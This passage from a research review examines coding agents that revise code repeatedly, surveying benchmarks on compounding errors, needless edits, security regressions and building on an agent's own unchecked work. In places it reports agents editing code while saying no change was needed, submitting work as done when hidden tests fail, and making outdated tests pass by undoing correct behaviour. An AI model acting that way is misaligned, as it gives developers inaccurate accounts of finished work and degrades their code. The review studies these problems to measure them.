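GPT-5.1's readability rewrites settled down, as the previous section described, with most of the change coming early. The second pass already left 76% of lines unchanged. Peitek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 17 files too recent to have been in the model's training data. But when the prompt stressed naming, renamings still affected about a fifth of all lines in later passes. When the prompt stressed comments, versions two passes apart were sometimes more alike than consecutive ones, which suggests that the model was undoing its own changes.

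The average program grew from 58 lines of code in the original to 73 in the settled version, and the number of methods (named blocks of code) roughly doubled, from three to six.

For 154 of the 230 programs, Peitek and colleagues could also run existing tests, which they did not show to GPT-5.1 during the rewriting. The pass rate fell by less than 1% per rewrite. The failures were mostly in unusual cases such as empty input, and a later rewrite occasionally repaired one. A steady loss of 1% per rewrite would leave 37% of the tests passing after 100 rewrites. The loss would probably slow down, because later rewrites change so little, but five rewrites are too few to tell.

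Current agents seem less likely to stop making changes. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated developer asked Codex and Claude Code to refactor the same code ten times in a row, without saying what was wrong with it. The 60 projects were 50 short, clean algorithm implementations and ten student programs that had received good grades. The five models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns.

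Standard measures of code quality improved mostly in the first turn. After that, the agents kept adding code, and the parts of the programs became more dependent on one another. GPT-5.4 changed about 31 times as many lines as a short algorithm originally contained before first declining to edit it. The lowest figure for any model was about eight times. For each algorithm, GPT-5.4 also removed an average of 13 elements it had added earlier, compared with 1.5 for GPT-5.5.

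Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop on the algorithms, after about three turns on average. But it often started again when the next request arrived, and its later edits came to 6.7 times the size of the original code. On the student programs, it edited the code in 72% of the turns in which its messages seemed to say that no change was needed. (A keyword search identified these messages, and more than a quarter of its matches were wrong, so the percentage is approximate.)

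The agents were following instructions, since the developer asked for refactoring ten times, but an outer loop with a fixed prompt makes the same kind of repeated request. The experiment resembles the plugin version of Ralph more than the original, because the agents kept their conversation between turns. It measured how much the agents changed, not whether the programs still worked, so we can't use it to estimate how often repeated refactoring breaks a program.

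### Security under repeated revision

Ordinary tests mostly check that a program works for a cooperative user. A revision can remove a protection against attackers and still pass these tests, so security is one area where uninspected revisions could do lasting harm.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o revise each one ten times under four kinds of request: to make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply improve it. The early versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, rounds three to seven averaged 4.7, and the last three rounds averaged 6.2.

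One program began with a safe function for allocating memory. When asked to make it faster, GPT-4o removed a bounds check in the first round. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory manager, which sometimes used memory after releasing it.

The paper's abstract instead reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five iterations, and later work repeats this figure, but the averages are better evidence. The results section doesn't contain the counts needed to derive the 37.6%. It can't be an increase over the starting programs, which had no known vulnerabilities. It is also much smaller than the rise in the overall average, which more than doubled between the early and middle rounds.

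The 387 vulnerabilities partly reflect growth in the code, though. Requests for new features produced 158 of them, and code that does more has more places to go wrong. Requests for better security produced only 38, but even in these runs the code usually ended up less secure than it began.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment with 96 series of ten revisions by GPT-4o. In 43.7% of the series, an automatic analyser found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The rate varied by type of request, from 28.6% for security to 52.8% for new features. These separate rates are best taken as approximate, because if the 96 series were divided equally among the four types, they would give an overall rate of 41.0% rather than 43.7%, and none of them would correspond to a whole number of series.

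A much smaller share of series got worse with newer models, between 4.2% and 10.5% for DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano. But Chen and colleagues counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities this time, so the models can't be credited with all of the improvement. The average number of these vulnerabilities per program rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano and fell by 0.01 for Claude and 0.13 for DeepSeek, so increases in some programs roughly balanced decreases in others.

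The analyser misses some losses. When asked to simplify one program, a model deleted the function that checked user input before it reached a database. The analyser reported nothing, because the remaining code matched none of its vulnerability patterns. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code as well.

They report that blocking every change the analyser flagged raised the share of series with these hidden losses from 12.5% to 20.8%. With 96 series per method, that is an increase from 12 to 20, which could easily be due to chance.

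How researchers count regressions can matter as much as which model they test. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large repair descriptions of cloud systems, with a checker reporting the remaining errors after each round. In 13.8% of the runs, a security check that had passed later failed. That figure includes cases where the check failed for one part of the system but still passed for another. Excluding these cases lowers the rate to 3.3% but misses real losses, such as one of two storage areas losing its encryption.

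By the broader count, 37% of the regressions disappeared in later rounds, and the overall pass rate rose from 73% to about 83%. This suggests that code can improve overall despite individual regressions. However, these models revised their code against a checker, so the result doesn't show that revising without one is safe.

### What carries over to current agents

The measured repair and damage rates come from models much weaker than those in today's coding agents. Wang-Lin and colleagues say larger models, clear goals and multi-file projects remain to be studied, and Gao and colleagues give a similar warning about their function-level experiments. Nobody seems to have measured α and β for a current agent working on a whole codebase without feedback.

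Coding agents also make needless edits. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports for Python projects in which the bug was already fixed, so the right response was to leave the program alone. Agents running five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, changed it anyway in 35–65% of cases. More reasoning made little difference for the one model on which this was tested. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports needless edits in 60–90% of runs in a similar experiment.

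Passing their own tests doesn't reliably stop agents from editing either. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 4,860 runs in which, at some point after the agent's first edit, all the tests it was running had passed. The agent kept editing afterward in 62% of them.

Many of these edits may be harmless. A revision can't break a program without changing it, so the damage rate can't exceed the share of needless edits on the same tasks. It could be far lower, as Laban and colleagues' Python experiment suggests. Most of their models made and reversed precisely specified changes with essentially no loss. Vague requests are riskier because they imply that something is wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged verified work after being told that it was faulty.

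Instructions can reduce needless editing. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that telling models to preserve the original code made their changes smaller in most cases. Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first, and then either fix it or leave the code alone. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left already-fixed code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65%. But when the earlier fix was faulty and the code still needed work, the model changed it in only 18.7% of cases, down from 29.3%. The steering experiment on Qwen also reduced both damage and repair.

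These results are also harder to apply to large codebases. A 40-line program can sensibly be called right or wrong, but almost every large codebase has an error somewhere. If a project has 100 independent functions and each has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is about 37%. For a codebase, α and β are more useful as rates for each required behaviour. Even then, the two-state model treats each behaviour separately, although one broken function can cause failures in everything that calls it.

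## Unnoticed mistakes that later work builds on

An unnoticed mistake can spread when a later change copies or relies on it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, describe a case from python_unidiff, a library that reads patches (text files that list changes to code). They asked Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. The agent's code dropped the line endings when it split the string, and the hidden tests failed. In a new session, they asked the same agent to let the library's main class accept strings as well. The agent found its earlier function, reused the faulty splitting and failed again. When it started from the developers' version of the first change, it solved the second task.

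The first failure is a *silent miss*, a request that the agent reports as done although its hidden tests fail. In an outer loop, the agent treats this code as finished in the next iteration. Measuring the harm from a miss requires trying the same later request on code with and without it. Observing a long run that goes wrong isn't enough, because the later requests may have been harder anyway.

### Twenty requests in a row

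In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) made this kind of comparison with BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains from 140 open-source Python projects. Every chain is a series of 20 requests, each carried out on the code left by the previous one.

Cuadron and Gupta made requests from consecutive commits that changed both a project's program and its tests. The developers' new tests had to fail before the change and pass after it. A language model then wrote a specification from those tests, without seeing the developers' solution. The typical specification is about 490 words and names the functions the tests call. Models from three families checked each specification against its tests. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain only if the developers' own changes passed all the hidden tests at every step.

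The agent receives each specification in a fresh conversation, along with the code its previous run left. It can run commands and write its own tests. When it submits its work, a separate grader runs the hidden tests for this specification and the earlier ones. The agent is not told the result or that the specifications form a chain, and the next one follows whether or not the code passed.

Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted every chain eight times in mini-swe-agent, a minimal agent program. Cuadron and Gupta also tried four of the models in three fuller programs, including Codex, on 58 of the chains. None of these programs increased the number of completed chains.

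### Four completion rates

The results include several completion rates that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What has to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | The tests for one request, done on its own | 95% on average |
| Requests within chains | The request's own tests and any that earlier requests left failing | 66–84%, depending on the model |
| Whole chains | Every hidden test, after the twentieth request | 51% on average |
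| Whole chains, strict | Every request's tests at its own step, with no working test ever broken | 28–56%, depending on the model |

Much of the drop from 95% to 66–84% comes from the way the grader counts rather than from a loss of skill. Suppose an agent misses request 5, never repairs it and does everything else perfectly. It gets credit for only 4 of 20 requests, because requests 6 to 20 count as incomplete while the tests for request 5 are still failing. The agents caused a new failure, in the current request or in earlier work, at 8.6% of requests.

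The whole-chain rate is a looser measure because it depends only on the final code. An agent can miss a request, fix the mistake ten requests later, by accident or on purpose, and still complete the chain. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of chains by this measure, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39.2%. The strict rates are 10 to 15 percentage points lower for most models.

### How small failure rates compound

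If an agent introduces a fault at a fraction *h* of requests, and the requests are independent, the share of chains without any fault after *n* requests is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Small values of *h* are enough to spoil most long chains:

| Failure rate per request | Without a fault after 20 requests | Without a fault after 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54% | 4.8% |
| 4.5% | 40% | 1.0% |
| 6% | 29% | 0.2% |

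The 20-request figures are close to the strict results. In chains that had gone well so far, the models failed at roughly 3–6% of requests. When Cuadron and Gupta applied the formula to each model's failure rate, the prediction was always within three percentage points of the strict result of the first attempt. For Opus 5.5, the formula predicted 56.8% and the result was 55.7%. For 90% of 20-request chains to have no faults, an agent could fail at only about one request in 190.

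The figures for 100 requests are extrapolated and may be optimistic, because every model failed at least as often over the last five requests as over the first five. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. One likely reason is that the code accumulates behaviour that later changes can break.

However, this compounding does not show whether mistakes cause further mistakes. A chain's first fault always occurs on code that has passed every earlier test, so the strict results would be the same even if broken code did no harm. At the 95% success rate for single requests, only 36% of chains would have no fault after 20 requests. Much of the gap between 95% and 51% therefore comes from compounding alone, and evidence that earlier mistakes harm agents' later work has to come from what happens after the first fault.

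The failures also aren't independent. If each attempt had an independent 51% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed on 99.7% of chains, but the actual figure was 71%. When two models both failed on a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Rerunning the loop or switching models will therefore often lead to failure in the same place.

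### Is agent-written code a worse base?

Unlike the code in most benchmarks, the code in the middle of a chain was written by an agent and never checked. Cuadron and Gupta tested these two differences separately.

To test whether it matters who wrote the existing code, researchers had each model implement the first few requests of a chain, retrying each request until the code passed its hidden tests. The model then tried the next request eight times on its own code and eight times on the developers' version. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average one point lower on the model's own code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

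Two features of the experiment may make this gap look smaller than it is. Each model failed to produce any verified starting code in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, so the comparison leaves out projects that were especially hard for it. Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains from the benchmark because a model failed a hidden test when it started from its own code but passed when it started from the developers' code. They reasoned that such a test must depend on details of the developers' solution that the specification didn't mention. That is a fair reason to drop a test, but in these cases the agent's code was also a worse starting point.

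*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. Its method, CodeThread, takes a bug report or feature request from an existing benchmark, deletes the contents of the functions involved, and has an agent rewrite them. The researchers kept the rewritten code only if it passed the existing tests and didn't already solve the request. The same model then attempted the request on its own code and on the original human code.

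They tested four models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, on four benchmarks. The models succeeded less often on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 13.1 points, and more often in three. The average loss was about 5.5 points across the 406 tasks on which all four models could be compared. Each model tried each version only once, so individual differences could be due to chance, but the direction is fairly clear. In 454 cases, a model succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64% of these it was the version with human code.

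Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted these failures. Standard measures of complexity explained little. The clearest signal in the rewritten code was a change in how a function checked its input or handled errors. For example, a function might now return an empty value where the original had stopped with an error. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.8 times as high. The existing tests hadn't caught these changes, and the agent usually left them in place during the next task. A judging model traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to a change of this kind.

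This makes the gap harder to attribute to style or clarity. Some of the "correct" agent code behaved differently from the original in ways that no test covered, and those differences are themselves unnoticed mistakes. The share of the harm that comes from missed mistakes rather than worse code therefore depends on how thorough the tests are.

SWE-Maintain, the source of the python_unidiff example, makes the comparison over slightly longer histories. It has 100 series of three requests from 50 Python projects. Pan and colleagues ran the second and third requests in each series twice, once on the developers' earlier changes and once on the agent's own. They tested five agent programs with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

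The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these requests when building on their own earlier work. The loss grew from 4.0 points at the second request to 7.2 at the third. At the first request, where both versions start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, which suggests roughly how much the results vary by chance. When all the earlier tests also had to pass, the loss on later requests rose to 14.0 points.

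Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's code already failed an earlier test. In about two thirds of the pairs it did, and the agent did 7.6 points worse on the new task alone than when it started from the developers' code. In the other third, the agent did 1.4 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better. When the earlier tests also had to keep passing, it did slightly better on its own code. Both of these smaller differences could be chance.

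These results are compatible with those of Patel and colleagues if building on agent code that passes its tests lowers later performance by only a few points. The drop may also have shrunk, since Patel and colleagues tested older models. Models may have seen the developers' code in training, which could make it easier for them to work with. Pan and colleagues raise this concern about their own comparison, and it applies to CodeThread too.

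One of their cases shows that code that passes its tests can still be a bad base for later work. Claude Code had to make parse_crontab, a small scheduling library, work with Python 3, which had dropped a name the library used. The developers defined the old name once for the whole file, but the agent replaced it only in the function the task exercised. Its change passed the tests for that request and the next. Later code from the project relied on the developers' definition, so eight of ten tests failed at the third request, for a reason unrelated to that request.

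### What a silent miss does to the next request

For most agent-written code, then, the more important question is whether it works. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents succeed less often as unrepaired failures accumulate in the code they start from:

| Failed requests beneath the new one | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.9% | 90.7% |
| One | 93.6% | 89.4% | 84.2% |
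| Two | 91.9% | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| Three or more | 78.1% | 69.1% | 66.5% |

The table exaggerates the harm the failures do, because code with three failures usually comes from late in a difficult chain, where the next request would be hard even if the code had no failures.

Cuadron and Gupta ran a more direct experiment, starting from individual unnoticed mistakes. The agent went on to the next request as usual, and they counted only failures of that request's own tests, so the original mistake couldn't be counted twice. Across five models, the failure rate was about 18 percentage points higher than after a request that had passed. But this comparison has a similar weakness, because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder.

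For three models, they therefore gave the agent the same requests on the developers' code from the same point in the chain:

| Model | Failure rate after a silent miss | Same requests on the developers' code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

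This is the best evidence that an unnoticed mistake makes the next failure more likely. Harder requests account for about half of the original difference for Fable 5, more than a third for GPT-6 Astra and none of it for Kimi K3. The code accounts for the rest. For Fable 5 alone, the remaining difference could still be due to chance.

The code being compared differs in author as well as correctness, but the authorship experiment suggests that the author matters little for these three models. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because each model made only two attempts per request on the developers' code, and two of the models ran with different reasoning settings there. However, a separate observation supports the same conclusion, since the next request after an outside message had led the agent to repair the miss failed about as rarely as on code that had never been wrong.

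Changes to the same faulty function seem to explain at most part of the harm a miss does to the next request. When the next request didn't touch the missed request's code, failure was still 14 to 26 points more common than on the developers' code. These estimates rest on fewer cases and have very wide intervals, one of which reaches zero.

SWE-Maintain supports the same conclusion with different projects and a different kind of failure. In 28% of the cases where Pan and colleagues found failing tests in the starting code, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous request, so the next agent started with a missing feature rather than a subtle fault. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Here too, the agent did 4.4 points worse on the new task than it did when starting from the developers' code.

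Restarting the conversation doesn't prevent the harm. Cuadron and Gupta took the same broken code and either continued the conversation that had produced the mistake or started a new one. For Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6, the failure rate on the next request hardly changed, and for Fable 5 it was 4.1 points higher in the new conversation. Fresh conversations may help a Ralph loop in other ways, but this experiment gives no evidence that they help an agent notice or work around a mistake in the files.

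### Growth against repair

In the random-walk model, the outcome depended on whether existing errors cause new ones (at rate *a*) faster than the agent removes them (at rate *k*). The BOBA-Bench figures allow a rough estimate of both rates. The estimate of *a* is the extra chance of failure after a silent miss, taken from the comparison with the developers' code. The estimate of *k* is the share of newly failing tests that pass again after the next request, when nobody tells the agent about the failures.

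| Model | New failures caused per existing one (*a*) | Share repaired at the next request (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

By these estimates, Fable 5 repairs errors faster than they multiply, GPT-6 Astra repairs them at about the same rate, and Kimi K3 repairs them more slowly. The estimates are too rough to rank the models, because *a* counts requests while *k* counts tests, and the intervals for *a* are wide. But they suggest that current agents work near the boundary between stable and unstable code, where a moderate change in either rate could determine whether errors accumulate over a long run.

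The values of *k* are probably too high for older faults, because most repairs came within one or two requests of the failure. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again before it ended. Depending on the model, 14–28% of requests ended with an earlier failure still in place.

### How agents miss their own mistakes

A chain of requests that has been going well most often fails because the agent does what it was asked but breaks something else. In 38.5% of first failures, every test for the new request passed and only earlier behaviour broke, so someone who tested just the new feature would have accepted the work. Of all first failures that broke earlier behaviour, 85% broke something from an earlier request in the same chain. The nearest such request was typically three back, so the agent was usually undoing its own recent work.

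One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer writes above a function, in this case to turn it into a command. GPT-5.6 implemented them, and two of them correctly registered a command even when used alone. Request 9 asked that the three decorators work together on one function. In a new conversation, the agent searched the commit history for behaviour to preserve. It saw that the latest commit had introduced the decorators and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them, and the two no longer registered anything when used alone.

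The tests in the project passed, so the agent submitted its work, and two hidden tests from request 8 stayed broken until the end of the chain. Five of the ten models avoided this mistake on their first attempt. The agent had no copy of the earlier specification and no test that would have caught the mistake, and it assumed that nobody depended on the code because the code was new.

To classify the remaining failures, Cuadron and Gupta had a model read the 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts. It found that the agent had left out part of the specification in 14% of them, written the wrong logic in 11%, and written new code that the program never reached in 7%. These shares are approximate because two judging models gave the same label to only 55% of failures in an earlier check.

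Agents ran tests in 97% of requests, but a passing test run was a poor indicator of whether the request was finished. Submissions that followed a passing run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, and 59% of the misses followed a passing run. Testing may still have helped agents find and fix many errors before they submitted. But once an agent is satisfied with its work, its own passing tests provide almost no further evidence that the work is correct.

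The main reason is that the agent writes both the code and the tests from the same understanding of the request. If it overlooks a requirement, it won't test for it. If it misreads one, it may write a test that confirms the misreading, as the agent did when its test expected 40 minutes from the Pomodoro timer. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the specification alone. Only 30–56% of these test sets passed on the developers' correct code, so a failing test was often itself wrong.

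Running the project's whole test suite doesn't solve the problem either, because the suite may lack tests for recent work or contain outdated ones. In a chain from lkml, a library for a data-modelling language, request 2 was for a new output format without a colon. Fable 5 implemented it correctly, but two old tests still required the colon because the developers' updated versions were among the hidden tests. Two requests later, the agent, working in a fresh conversation, found these tests failing. It confirmed that they had failed before its own change, but made them pass anyway by putting the colon back.

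In the timer's third iteration, an agent also trusted a test over correct behaviour, but a later request happened to restore the right format. This kind of error is partly due to the benchmark, whose instructions forbade agents to modify tests. In an ordinary project, the agent that changed the format could have updated the tests at the same time.

### Limits of BOBA-Bench

Some of the recorded failures aren't the agents' fault. A second judging model reran 1,733 suspicious or unexplained failures and attributed 795 of them, about one in six of all failures, to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. If the same share applied to first failures, a measured rate of 4.5% per request would really be about 3.75%. Errors would then compound more slowly but still severely, with 47% of chains instead of 40% getting through 20 requests without a fault.

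Nobody has yet checked a sample of the specifications by hand. The models that audited them had access to the hidden tests, so they may have used knowledge the agent lacked when judging unclear sentences. As of August 2026, before some later rewriting, two models had repeatedly failed to solve about one in five of the specifications. Cuadron and Gupta kept these because the developers' code passed the tests and the auditing models found no gap in the text.

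The projects are also small, and all are in Python. The median one had about 420 lines of code at the start of its first chain. Each chain has 20 requests, but only 29% of requests use something that the request just before them introduced, and the longest sequence of such dependencies in a typical chain has six steps. In a large system where more code depends on each function, a miss might do more damage, but it might also cause a visible crash sooner.

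Three of the Claude models could reproduce 14–19% of sampled changes from these projects almost word for word, so they had probably seen the code in training. They didn't complete noticeably more chains in the projects they remembered, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage.

The most important difference for someone running a Ralph loop is what the agent can read. BOBA-Bench hides the tests for earlier requests and gives the agent only the current specification, whereas an agent in a Ralph loop can normally read all the specifications and tests. When Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the code, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had success rates 4 to 5 points higher on the next request, regardless of who had written the existing code. The tests helped preserve old behaviour and showed the agent which names and conventions the project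 used.

In another respect, BOBA-Bench is easier than many real loops, because its long specifications describe exactly the behaviour that the tests check. SWE-Maintain's instructions have a median length of 24 words, and the best combination of agent program and model solved only 53% of the first requests, before its own earlier work could interfere. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but short instructions probably explain part of that gap. A loop that works from a brief to-do list may therefore miss far more than 3–6% of its requests.

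## Whether long runs recover, slow down or stall

The BOBA-Bench estimates put current agents near the boundary between stable and unstable code. Over a long run, an agent could add faults at a steady or increasing rate, repair enough of them to recover, or reach a point where further work achieves almost nothing. Scores on single tasks don't help much in predicting which will happen. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of a well-known set of real bug reports, but it started each one from code that people had written and checked.

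### New features gained, old ones broken

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer stretches of real development. The benchmark was released in March 2026 as EvoClaw and later renamed. It covers seven open-source projects in five programming languages and groups the commits between releases into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work. The original developers' changes average 570 lines per milestone. Each project has between 9 and 23 milestones, and a milestone becomes available once the agent has finished those it depends on. The agent keeps building on its own code, while a separate grader tests a copy after each milestone.

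The score combines two quantities. *Recall* is the share of the tests for new behaviour that the code now passes. *Precision* weighs these newly passing tests against the old ones that now fail:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either is low.

An average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for old behaviour. If an agent passes 15 of the 17 and breaks 10 old tests, its recall is 88%, its precision 62% and its score 73%. If it breaks 100 old tests instead, precision drops to 14% and the score to 24%, although more than 98% of the old tests still pass. So low precision doesn't mean that most of the program has stopped working.

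| Model and agent program | Recall | Precision | Score | Milestones with every test passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 55.2% | 37.3% | 38.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 56.3% | 37.8% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, Codex | 49.7% | 27.8% | 28.9% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 32.7% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 13.4% |

When Deng and colleagues gave agents the developers' code at the start of each milestone, the agents scored above 80%. The gap between these isolated milestones and continuous work was largest for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on isolated milestones and 21.1% in continuous work. Agents fully completed few milestones, and most of those were early ones.

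### What the plateau consists of

Deng and colleagues also plotted the running total of each agent's score. It rose almost in a straight line for isolated milestones but flattened in continuous work. They fitted the curve *y* = *a*(1 − e^(−*bx*)), where *x* is progress through the project and *a* is the total's ceiling. Deng and Chen put that ceiling at roughly 45% for Opus 4.6 in *EvoClaw*, a post about the benchmark.

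On such a curve, the pace of progress relative to the start is 1 − *y*/*a*, where *y* is the total score so far and *a* is the ceiling. If the total is 36–38% at the end of the recorded history, the agent is adding to its score at about a sixth to a fifth of its original pace. The ceiling is less certain, because any curve fitted with this formula has one. A logarithmic curve also flattens but has no ceiling, and the two are hard to tell apart with at most 23 milestones per project.

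Cumulative recall kept rising almost linearly, meaning that agents kept delivering new features at a fairly steady pace, but precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues describe a snowball effect, in which unrepaired regressions make the code harder to work on and so lead to more regressions.

However, the score can flatten even if errors don't snowball. The lists of old tests come from the original project, so a test that the agent breaks at one milestone and never repairs apparently counts as broken at every later one. Suppose that at each milestone an agent passes 15 of 17 new tests, breaks five more old ones and repairs none. Its score falls from 82% at the first milestone to 38% at the tenth and 24% at the twentieth, even though it makes mistakes at a constant rate.

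Recall is better evidence that the agent's own code makes features harder to add. A model needs an average recall of at least 67% to score 80%, because precision can't exceed 100%. Opus 4.6 had a recall of only 55–56% in continuous work, so models that score above 80% on isolated milestones must become less able to add features when they build on their own code.

Deng and colleagues followed each broken test in the Claude Code runs with Opus 4.6 until the agent repaired it or the run ended. The agent repaired some, but inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the problems later in the projects. Wrong logic caused about 57% of the recorded events, more than missing code or needless changes.

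Midway through a project, the agents typically needed fewer rounds for a milestone than for the same milestone in isolation, presumably because they already knew the code. Later they needed more. Near the end, some agents edited the same files over and over while others gave up early.

### A hundred changes to one server

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tested much longer sequences on a narrower task. An agent writes a server program that stores and returns data over the web, then receives up to 100 requests to change it. Each request combines five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. In the main experiments, a language model chose the changes from a fixed set of types, and an ordinary program generated the tests. The agent always has a file with all the information it needs to pass the tests. The tests contact the server from outside, so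 the agent can organise its code in any way. The longest runs produced about 6,000 lines of code.

A run ends at the first failure that the agent doesn't repair within its allowed retries. Without retries, the best of the seven open-weight models, GLM-5, lasted an average of 6.2 turns in mini-swe-agent, counting the initial build as a turn. In another agent program, OpenCode, it averaged 4.5 turns.

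All 26 combinations of model and agent program improved when Sobal and colleagues showed the agent detailed test failures and allowed two retries per turn. Under these conditions, GLM-5 lasted 57.0 turns in OpenCode but only 15.1 in mini-swe-agent. For the stronger models, additional retries helped up to about the fifth attempt.

We can convert these averages into failure rates if we assume the rate stays constant through a run. For GLM-5 in OpenCode, 4.5 turns correspond to a failure in about 18% of turns, and 57.0 turns to an unrepaired failure in about 1.2%. Each retry would then have fixed about three quarters of the failures it was used on. But we can't tell from an average whether the rate was constant, since a rate that starts low and rises can give the same number of turns.

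Retries were of little use without feedback on what had gone wrong. When the agent learned only that some test had failed, GLM-5 lasted 10.7 turns instead of 57.0, and Qwen3.5-122B lasted 2.8 instead of 39.4.

With few or no retries, most failures came from not following the instructions exactly, for example by accepting an empty value in a field that didn't allow one. With ten retries, technical accidents mattered more. Some agents tried to stop their server with a command so broad that it also killed the agent program. This happened in 11 of 20 runs of Nemotron Super, a weak model, in OpenHands. The limit for current agents may not be 6.2 turns, because Sobal and colleagues tested no closed models. A single configuration with GPT-5.5 would have cost them about $22,700.

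### The same work on clean and inherited code

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) compared isolated and cumulative work using SWE-STEPS, its April 2026 dataset of consecutive changes to Python projects. On a subset of 80 changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at 66% when it started each change from the developers' code and at 44% when it continued from its own. GPT 5.2 Chat fell from 56% to 49%. The agents saw test failures in both conditions and had up to three rounds to fix them. More than half of Sonnet's net loss came from a single project, sqlglot, where it went from 14 successes to four. Some of the loss may also have come from continuing the same conversation from one change to the next. When Gemini 3 Pro classified Sonnet's failures, the largest group, 20 of 45, was cases where the agent went back to an earlier request instead of doing the current one.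 A loop that starts each iteration with a fresh conversation might avoid many of these.

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested 13 models on 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, in which later requests sometimes reverse earlier ones. In one example, described in Schmid's *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, the agent builds a tool that keeps working on other targets after one fails, and four rounds later has to make it stop by default. Each attempt ended at its first failed round. Claude Opus 4.7 earned credit for 54.0% of the rounds, counting the best of four attempts, but solved 76.7% when it started each round from reference code. Part of this gap would exist even if the agent's own code did no harm, because one failure also loses the credit for all later rounds. Shen and colleagues also found that models could solve 57% of their failed rounds from the reference code.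 The same was true of 15% of first-round failures, which earlier code could not have caused, so some of these differences are due to chance.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven models on chains of related bug reports, nearly all of them three bugs long. With the correct fixes for earlier bugs in place, GPT-5.5 solved 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs. With its own earlier fixes in place, it solved 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%, even though each bug began with a fresh conversation. Across the seven models, 48% of the failures on later bugs in this setup were on bugs that the same model had solved when it started from the correct code. Where Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to one file, the cause was usually something that an earlier fix had left out. Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference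 on average.

### How the design shapes the curve

A falling success curve can mean different things depending on what happens after a failure. The table shows what to expect if agents fail at a constant rate and their faults don't harm later work.

| After a failure | Where this applies | Expected curve | What else could make it fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends | StaminaBench, EvoCode-Bench's main score | Falls by the same fraction at each step | Harder requests, larger code |
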